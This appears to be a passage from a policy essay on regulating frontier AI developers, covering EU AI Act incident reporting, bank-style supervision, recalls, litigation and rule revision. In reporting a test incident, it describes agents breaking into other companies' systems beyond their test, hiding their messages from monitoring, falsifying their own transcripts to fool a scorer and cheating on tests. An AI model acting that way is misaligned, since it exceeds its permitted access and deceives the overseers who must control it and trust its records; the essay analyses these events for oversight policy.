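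Two other arguments could bring the incident within the Act. The first is that a test is no longer just a test once the agents start operating on a stranger's computers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made a similar argument to the news service MLex (2026). The second is that internal use counts as placing the model on the market. The Commission told MLex that this reading might be right and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

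Küsters has the stronger argument about a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, but he gives too little weight to Sol and to the exception for real-world conditions. OpenAI probably had to report, at least under its commitments in the Code, although a duty to report shouldn't depend on which models happened to share a test. The Commission had not settled the question by October, when it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

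The state laws fit the incident even less well. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories that require actual harm and are uncertain whether the incident falls under the fourth, deception. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR has since found that agents researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. This makes deception easier to show, though the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The developer would still have to decide that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge this without the information a report is supposed to provide.

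### When the Commission knew

Public statements gave conflicting impressions of when European authorities found out. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (28 July) that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Three days later, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during other tests, had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

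Both statements can be true, because under the Act these reports go to the Commission's AI Office and Parliament has no right to receive them. The official was in a better position to know what the Commission had received. If "public" meant OpenAI's own announcement, the Commission knew by 21 July, but neither side has published the date.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from OpenAI's conference talk, which helps to estimate whether OpenAI met the five-day limit. According to this timeline, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face apparently still didn't know the attacker's identity on 16 July. If the two companies spoke on or after that date, a notice before the announcement on 21 July was in time. It may have been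 late if OpenAI's investigators had good reason to suspect their models earlier.

An informal briefing may not count as a first report under the Code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but doesn't give the date. In any case, the AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

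### How much goes unreported

Medicine has the best measurements of how often people fail to report. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used more intensive methods to find harmful drug reactions, then compared them with what had reached the official reporting schemes. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general-practice studies that looked at serious or severe reactions separately, the median fell to 80%, but in the comparable hospital studies it stayed at 95%.

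These figures shouldn't be applied to AI. They come largely from schemes in which doctors chose whether to report, and nobody has a count of AI incidents to compare with the number of reports. The causes of under-reporting are more useful. William Inman, a physician who worked on Britain's early drug-safety scheme, listed several among doctors, including ignorance of what to report, lack of interest or time, complacency, doubt about whether the drug was to blame, and fear of being sued.

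Ignorance and lack of time should be smaller obstacles to reporting for a frontier developer than for a doctor, because the developer has lawyers and only a few authorities to deal with. Doubt about the cause is at least as large an obstacle, because a harmful act may pass through several companies' software before anyone notices. Fear is a larger one, because a doctor who reports a bad reaction is usually reporting on somebody else's product, whereas a developer reports on its own and may be giving evidence to regulators, customers and the other side in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November.

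Complacency is a less obvious risk. Arnold and Llerena cite earlier METR work in which models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Staff who see such attempts every week may stop treating them as incidents, even when one goes much further than the others.

A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Küsters, describing OpenAI's talk, says the company's monitoring missed the agents' unauthorized communication, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. Some of the agents had written that their actions were illegitimate, but nobody had found those passages in the enormous volume of text. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped the company notice them sooner.

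OpenAI's own judgement of what is serious also appears to affect what regulators hear. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about it. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report. But the AI Office needs a way to check, and in this case it depended on outside researchers.

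In the other incident, agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report, and outsiders can't check because the reports are confidential. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson's confirmation, reported by Reuters, that OpenAI had filed one. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that there was a report but doubts that the Act required one, since a disused website full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property.

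### Broad definitions and too many reports

Widening the definition of a serious incident would capture more cases, but a regulator's staff may miss an important one if they spend their time on trivial ones. When EU data-protection law made companies report many more data breaches in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week. James Dipple-Johnstone, then its deputy commissioner, said that in about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting.

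Data-protection law covers almost every business, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator could talk to each of them about what is worth reporting. The number of events inside each company is harder to manage. A single test can involve thousands of agents, and METR's investigators could not read all the transcripts from this one incident themselves. If every attempt to cheat on a test were reportable, the AI Office would receive far more reports than it could use.

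Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and security failures could all qualify, whether or not anyone had been harmed. They would keep these reports short and require detailed ones only for a narrower class of events. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, grouping similar ones together. This seems sensible, although "likely to change understanding" would be hard to enforce against a developer that claimed not to be surprised.

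The Code of Practice already contains part of a two-level system. Hennis points out that near misses, which the Act never mentions, appear in several of the Code's measures on risk assessment. For instance, developers must consider them when identifying risks. But the Code does not require developers to report each near miss separately and promptly, and the Commission's incident template covers near misses only when they may be connected to a serious incident.

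A regulator could close much of this gap with a short list of events that a developer must report within days, even if they do no harm. The list should include theft of a model's weights, an agent's escape from a test environment, and any unauthorized access to a third party's computers. Developers could report lesser near misses in a quarterly summary. The break-in at Hugging Face would then have been reportable whichever models took part, and nobody would have had to decide whether a stolen dataset is property. Whether the RubyGems incident was reportable would have depended on what the agents did there, but a rule that also covered suspected access would have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office as soon as it had reason to suspect it.

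## Supervision, inspection and powers to correct

An incident report contains only what a developer has noticed and chosen to disclose. To learn more, a regulator needs the power to inspect the company, along with the power to order changes based on what it finds. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should give AI regulators both powers, as they have long done for bank regulators.

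### Information and discretion

Wills calls this approach supervision. Supervisors can read a company's internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level without first opening an investigation. They can then choose how to respond, for example by giving informal advice, insisting on a change, delaying a product or beginning formal enforcement. A company that is open with its supervisors can hope for lighter treatment, so it has a reason to cooperate.

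A regulator with broad access already exercises discretion, because it has to choose what to ask for. Discretion also helps when rules go out of date quickly. If a law prescribes a particular test of hacking ability and models become too good for it, legislators have to amend the law, whereas a supervisor with discretion can ask for a harder test the same week.

Under Wills's scheme, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about new abilities and internal uses that developers had not announced.

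In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because governments have only just begun to try the alternatives. California's reporting law, for example, is less than a year old. Still, a supervisor with access to a company's records might find problems that never appear in an incident report.

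### How supervision works at banks and reactors

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, watches the biggest banks most closely. In 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important US banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reviewing the banks' daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business, risks and internal controls. They also met regularly with people at the bank, from board members to business specialists. The Federal Reserve calls this continuous monitoring and expects it to give early signs of trouble.

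Supervisors sometimes examine one subject in depth, such as whether a bank could raise cash in a crisis. In a horizontal examination, they ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. They also rate each bank every year. When they find a weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent, and the bank must fix the weakness. If a rating is bad enough, they can draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that commits the bank to specific improvements.

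Supervisors mostly check how well a bank manages its risks and leave business decisions to its managers. They examine the underlying data themselves when a question is especially important or when they suspect the bank's summary is misleading.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations resident inspectors in offices at power plants. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists other parts of the nuclear regime, including a separate operating licence for each site, security clearances for staff and intensive formal training for operators. Being on site is useful because inspectors need to see pumps and valves. Bank supervisors have less need to be on site, and British ones mostly work from their own offices. Frontier AI is closer to banking because nearly all the evidence is digital.

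Supervision this close is expensive, so it suits industries with few companies where failures do great damage. The United States has eight banking groups under the fullest supervision and a little over 50 nuclear plants. Supervising Google, Anthropic and OpenAI with teams of the 2014 size would take 45 to 60 people in total.

### What an AI supervisor would read, and whom it would question

As a starting point, supervisors should be able to see any evidence that a developer's safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. That includes safety test results, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, records of what AI agents did inside the company, alerts from the company's monitoring systems, and the internal discussion that led to a release. Supervisors would sometimes need a version of the model without safeguards, and occasionally the weights themselves. They would need training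 data less often, perhaps when they suspected someone had planted harmful material in it.

If a developer reports that a new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, a supervisor could ask for every run of the relevant tests, including those the developer discarded, and rerun some of them on the version without safeguards. If the results differed, the supervisor would then ask the people who ran the original tests why.

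The EU's Code of Practice makes it easier for a supervisor to find the right people to question. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A supervisor could ask the owner of a risk why the company accepted it, the monitoring staff whether they agreed, and the assurance staff what they had checked independently. It could then ask board members what they had been told about the risk.

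Supervisors should also speak to engineers whom managers did not choose. Important facts can stay within one part of an organization, as news of the Boeing 737 MAX's design change did inside the FAA.

METR found it impossible to read all the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. A permanent supervisor would have the same problem every day, and would depend partly on the developer to sort and summarize its own records. The supervisor could limit that dependence by checking the summaries against records it picks at random.

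### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed under supervisors who had good access and wide discretion. The bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of the failure, the bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits.

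On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together these withdrawals would have been about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve had been the bank's main federal supervisor. Its staff published their review seven weeks later, along with records that are normally confidential. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* and detailed chapters. "Liquidity" is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.

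| Date | What supervisors saw and did |
|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | They rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong every year, although the bank repeatedly exceeded its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk. |
| November 2021 | A new, larger team issued six findings on liquidity. It considered a lower rating for governance but postponed the decision. |
| May 2022 | The team found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit. |
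| July–September 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need over 30 days. |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and planned a memorandum of understanding. |
| October 2022 | The bank made the assumptions in its stress test less conservative. Supervisors knew and planned to review the change in 2023. |
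| November 2022 | Supervisors issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, and planned another downgrade. |
| December 2022 | The team warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. |
| February 2023 | A briefing to the Federal Reserve Board named the bank as an example of a large firm with significant safety risks. |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closed with 31 findings open and the memorandum still in draft. |

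Supervisors had noticed most of the important weaknesses, some more than a year before the failure. They missed how dangerous the weaknesses were together, and they were slow to act on the ones they understood.

### Why the supervisors waited

The bank's earlier good ratings made it harder for supervisors to give it a bad one. In late 2021 the new team thought governance might deserve a downgrade, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Everyone involved agreed to gather more evidence first. The bank's profits also partly reassured supervisors about how it managed risk.

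Policy had also changed. In interviews for the review, staff described pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Decisions also needed wide agreement. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank, but in practice it sought approval from the Board's staff in Washington before changing a rating. The same staff rated San Francisco's supervision programmes "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. Drafting the memorandum of understanding took more than seven months, partly because several offices and California's regulator had to review it.

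Finally, supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth. In 2018 the Board raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of this bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. After the bank crossed the threshold, its new supervisory team put governance and liquidity first and postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. The Fed OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's size and complexity.

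Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, disputes the 2023 account. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that she thinks supervisors became "distracted". In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness similarly argued that examiners had shifted their attention from a bank's core financial risks to something like management consulting.

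The open findings partly support this view. Only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while more than a dozen concerned computer systems, data and access controls. But distraction cannot explain why supervisors judged the liquidity risk too leniently after examining it. They issued six liquidity findings in November 2021, yet left the bank's liquidity rating at satisfactory the next summer.

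A new outside review may settle more of this. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as quick and limited in scope. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the inspector general whether the new review was a waste of public money. The review's contractor had by then asked for more time.

One failure is not enough to judge how well supervision works in general, because the public never hears about the problems that supervisors persuade banks to fix quietly. Still, the case suggests that an AI regulator could have excellent access and act too late, especially if it waited for proof of harm. Rapid growth in capabilities would make this worse, because last year's good rating might have been based on much less capable models.

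A law could make delay harder without removing the supervisor's discretion. The Federal Reserve already presumed that a bad enough rating would lead to a memorandum of understanding, but the rating came late and the memorandum took a long time to draft. An AI law could instead specify events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and give the supervisor a fixed number of days to order a correction or record in writing why none was needed.

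Supervisors should also be suspicious when a company improves its results by changing the measurement. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* found that Silicon Valley Bank did this for liquidity and interest-rate risk. In April 2022, for example, the bank assumed that customers would keep their deposits longer, which reduced its modeled risk but not its actual risk. An AI developer could raise its threshold for a dangerous capability just as a new model was about to cross it. The change may be justified, but the supervisor should see the results under both the old and the new threshold.

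### Capture, arbitrary decisions and shared secrets

Supervisors may come to favour the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Some hope for a better-paid job at one of those companies. Others, after years of daily contact, adopt the company's view of what is reasonable. Wills thinks the risk is especially serious when companies can pay far more than the government, as AI developers can.

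Senior officials may also pressure examiners. Democratic senators have asked Bowman about press reports that she pressured or removed bank examiners after bank executives complained to her, according to the Senate Banking Committee. The senators' letter does not establish that the reports are true.

Regulators have several defences against capture. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before taking a job at a company they supervised. Horizontal examinations also help, because a team that has grown too tolerant of one company will be noticeably more lenient than the other teams. A regulator can also appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions, or give a second agency overlapping responsibility.

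Each defence has drawbacks. Rotation discards knowledge that took years to build, and a long wait before joining industry may put off good recruits. Overlapping agencies are harder to capture but slower to agree, as the draft memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank showed. For frontier AI, horizontal examinations seem to offer the most benefit relative to their drawbacks, because there are few companies to compare and supervisors need the comparison anyway to learn what good practice is.

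Discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions. Two developers might get different treatment for the same conduct, or a company might not know how to comply. Overcautious supervisors could hold back useful products, and a government could threaten delays to punish a company for unrelated political reasons. Wills's main answer is to give the supervisor a narrow remit that covers only the most capable developers and focuses on the most serious risks. Written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would also help.

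However, the more a supervisor has to prove before it acts, the more likely it is to repeat the delays in supervising Silicon Valley Bank. One compromise is to require less evidence for temporary measures than for permanent ones. For example, a supervisor could pause a release for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, but would need to persuade a court to extend the pause for months.

Secrets shared with a supervisor can be stolen from the supervisor as well as from the developer. A foreign government that wanted a developer's weights or training methods might find the supervisor easier to break into. The simplest remedy is for supervisors to examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. They could keep test results and correspondence on their own systems, but those systems would still need strong security, since a list of a model's known weaknesses would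 be useful to an attacker.

Confidentiality hides the supervisor's mistakes as well as the company's secrets. The public learned how supervisors had rated Silicon Valley Bank only after it collapsed. An AI supervisor could publish its findings after a delay, with sensitive technical details removed, so that outsiders could judge its work before a disaster occurs.

### Regulating the developer or the model

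Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that oversight should concentrate on companies, and also propose that the law identify those companies by their characteristics. Most frontier-AI laws instead start with the model, usually with the amount of computation used to train it.

Some argue that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding, but it almost certainly fell below the computation threshold that California legislators had proposed that year. Computation is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide, for instance, whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

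A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring the model under regulation.

Some serious risks don't belong to any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one could act on its own and the other could provide information about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

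One illustrative law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in any of its models, with extra reports before major decisions. Because the law would apply to companies, nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as new.

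A company could try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry this small. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They accept that regulating large developers would then not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

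Their argument is convincing for continuing supervision, which would otherwise have to start again with each version of a model. It is less convincing for powers of correction, because a withdrawal order has to identify what the company must withdraw, and a developer that spends far less than $1 billion can still publish dangerous weights. The two approaches can be combined, as California's law already does with thresholds for both computation and revenue.

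### The AI Office's powers, in order

The EU gives its AI Office a sequence of powers over general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers are meant to escalate.

Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. These can include technical documentation, summaries of training data and the Model Reports that signatories of the Code of Practice prepare.

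If those answers are insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before doing so, it may open a structured dialogue in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards.

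Under Article 93, the office can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This condition protects providers against hasty orders, but it could delay the office's response in an emergency.

The office may hold another structured dialogue before it orders anything. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often settle cases this way. Settling is faster than a contested order, and the provider probably knows better than the office which fix will work. The danger is that the office accepts a vague promise. A useful commitment would specify the change, the deadline and the test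 for whether it worked.

Article 101 backs all this with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a higher turnover, so Christoph puts its maximum above €9 billion. The €15 million figure is the higher limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15% of annual turnover.

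Article 101 applies the same ceiling, 3% of turnover, to refusing information or access, though Christoph gives a lower figure of 1%. With a lower ceiling, a company with something to hide might save money by refusing to answer. The powers also reach any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These powers fall short of supervision in Wills's sense. The office has considerable discretion, but it mostly gets information by asking for it. Articles 91 to 93 give it no express right to interview employees or attend internal meetings. The office could come closer to supervision through regular requests and informal meetings, as long as developers cooperated.

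### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

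More than 30 providers received a request, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Most requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

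Christoph suggested in May that early requests to all signatories of the Code would set a routine standard and reveal gaps before they became accepted practice. The August requests partly did this. They may have missed the two developers whose models had just broken into other companies' systems, although the office was already talking to both. Informal contact can be quicker than a formal request, but outsiders can't tell what the office asked or whether it got a full answer.

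The Commission's tone hardened in September. On the 11th, the day researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems, Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

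By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether this testing was connected with Article 92, and the developers may have given access voluntarily. By October the Commission was investigating both companies, Euronews reported. The Commission does not appear to have imposed a fine or ordered a measure under Article 93 by early December.

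After four months, it is too early to call this weak enforcement. Christoph compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. But a frontier AI developer may replace a model several times before the Commission finishes a case about it.

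### What a recall can achieve

Recalling an AI model means different things depending on who holds the copies, unlike recalling a car, which brings the vehicle back to a garage.

If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can switch off access for European customers within hours. Cornelißen observes that American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had already shown how fast a model version can become unavailable. Businesses that depend on the model would bear much of the cost of a recall. Cornelißen advises them to build software that lets them switch models by changing a setting. The threat of a recall becomes more credible as more businesses do this.

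A European recall would not stop the developer from running the model elsewhere. An agent in an American data centre can attack a European computer over the internet even if Europeans cannot buy access to it. Losing European revenue might persuade a developer to fix the model everywhere, but EU law could not guarantee that. For many problems, a narrower restriction would work better, such as disabling a model's ability to run code until the developer repairs a safeguard.

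A recall is much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people already hold copies. The developer can remove the official download and stop supporting the model, and hosting platforms may delete their copies, which would slow the spread among ordinary businesses. To achieve more, the AI Office would have to act before publication, when it can still ask for an evaluation or obtain a binding commitment to delay.

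The office can't withdraw a model from the market if the company uses it only internally, so it would need to order limits on how staff use the model, such as barring it from the internet or from changing the code of its own monitoring system. It is unsettled whether the Act covers such a model, and the office may not know that the model exists. The strongest practical reason for Wills's kind of supervision is that a supervisor with continuing access could learn about the model and demand changes before anyone outside the company could use it.

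### Correction through the courts

A state can also try to correct a developer by suing it. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

A lawsuit has some advantages over supervision. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, which goes beyond the AI Office's express powers. A judge has no continuing relationship with the company, so is harder to capture. Much of the evidence and the reasons for the decision usually become public, so other developers can learn what a court considers careless.

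Courts are slow, however. California filed its case four months after the attack, and a trial could be years away. A judge can order temporary measures sooner, but would have to decide which safeguards are adequate without a technical staff to check whether they work. The case also concerns only one company and one set of events, whereas a supervisor that learned how OpenAI's agents had escaped could ask every other developer the next day whether its test environment had the same weakness.

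The law available to a court also matters. SB 1047, the California bill whose threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages when a developer's lack of reasonable care caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and the known damage to Hugging Face was in any case far less than $500 million. SB 53, which California passed instead, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading developer.

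Litigation could also make supervision harder. If a company expects its frank answers to a regulator to be used in a lawsuit, its lawyers will advise it to be less frank. Legislators could protect information that developers give to supervisors from use in court, but injured people might then lose evidence they need. A settlement could avoid part of this problem by requiring OpenAI to accept an outside monitor for several years, but this court-ordered supervision would not cover its competitors.

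## How rules are revised as evidence changes

A recall order or a lawsuit corrects one developer but doesn't change the rules. If the rules rest on outdated evidence, somebody has to notice, decide what should change and have the legal power to change it. American presidents have been telling agencies to review and update their rules since the 1970s, with little result.

### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses "planned adaptation" for a policy that officials have committed in advance to re-evaluate from scratch, with a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. Rewriting a rule after a disaster doesn't qualify, because events forced the change.

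To find out how common this is, McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives to review US federal rules and screened them twice. They first checked whether the agency had carried out each initiative and had changed the substance of its rules. More than half failed this check. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

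They then checked the remaining initiatives against both conditions. Some agencies were "changing without learning", meaning they altered or dropped rules without gathering new information about what the rules had achieved. Others were "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

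An informal search identified five programmes, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition, though there may be others. The search examined procedures rather than results, so it cannot show that these programmes protected people better than fixed rules would have. In all five, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide whether to change the rule.

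### Air quality and aircraft accidents

The air-quality programme is the most developed of the five. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants, and Congress requires it to review the science behind each limit every five years. EPA research staff first summarize what scientists know about a pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside specialists then checks that the summary is sound and up to date. The EPA's policy officials wait for this check before considering whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency. This order makes it harder for them to adjust the science to fit a limit they already prefer.

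The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Even so, by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible black smoke. Later studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, so the EPA limited those under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5 micrometres. Congress had given the agency more money for particle research than it requested, and a ten-year programme focused on questions the coming reviews would have to answer. Without a scheduled review, researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that officials consider closed.

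AI regulation may similarly need to move away from training computation, which, like visible smoke, is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger.

Aviation relies on investigations rather than scheduled reviews to revise its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil air accident, studies near misses and recommends changes. Congress made it independent in 1975, after critics accused an aircraft maker, the FAA and the White House of resisting its advice on faulty cargo doors. FAA staff may help with an investigation but may not join the deliberations on the cause. According to a congressional research report that McCray and colleagues cite, authorities have carried out over 80% of the board's recommendations across all forms of transport. AI has no equivalent body. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's cooperation, but no law requires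 a regulator to respond to METR's findings.

### What the European Commission can change alone

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, let the Commission amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these measures itself, within limits set by the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the current powers. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The powers last five years and renew automatically unless either institution objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

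| Part of the AI Act | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Particular high-risk uses within the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment | Delegated act |
| The computation threshold for models with systemic risk, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | Delegated act |
| Annexes on technical documentation and conformity assessment | Delegated act |
| New areas of high-risk use, banned practices, core definitions, developers' main duties, fines and starting dates | New legislation |
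| Code of Practice | The AI Office organizes a revision, and each developer decides whether to sign |

The threshold is the most important of these for frontier AI. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend it as technology develops. The Commission can therefore raise or lower it, or add other indicators of a model's capabilities, without a new law.

The Code of Practice is even easier to revise, because no legislature has to vote on it. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision where appropriate, but sets no date. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must regularly evaluate whether the Code is achieving its aims and publish its assessment of whether the Code is adequate. A developer that signed the current version could refuse to sign a stricter one, but would still have to comply with the Act.

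The European Commission's *Article 112*, a page in its online edition of the Act, sets out the reviews it must carry out. The main ones are:

- **Every year:** whether to change the high-risk uses in Annex III or the list of banned practices.
- **By 2 August 2028, then every four years:** whether to add or extend areas in Annex III, change the transparency rules or strengthen supervision.
- **By 2 August 2029, then every four years:** the Act as a whole.

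The computation threshold has no review date of its own. The yearly review is also limited in scope. The European Commission's report on it left out the areas listed in Annex III because the Commission does not have to examine them until 2028. The Commission could not use a delegated act to add a dangerous use that appeared outside those areas.

These dates meet the condition that officials commit in advance to a review. The AI Act is weaker on gathering evidence. Incident reports and developers' Model Reports will supply some, and the AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk levels, but the Act provides for no research programme aimed at the reviews, like the one on airborne particles. The same body, the Commission, interprets the evidence and decides what to propose. A board of national representatives and a panel of independent experts can advise it, but neither makes the final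 judgment on what the evidence shows.

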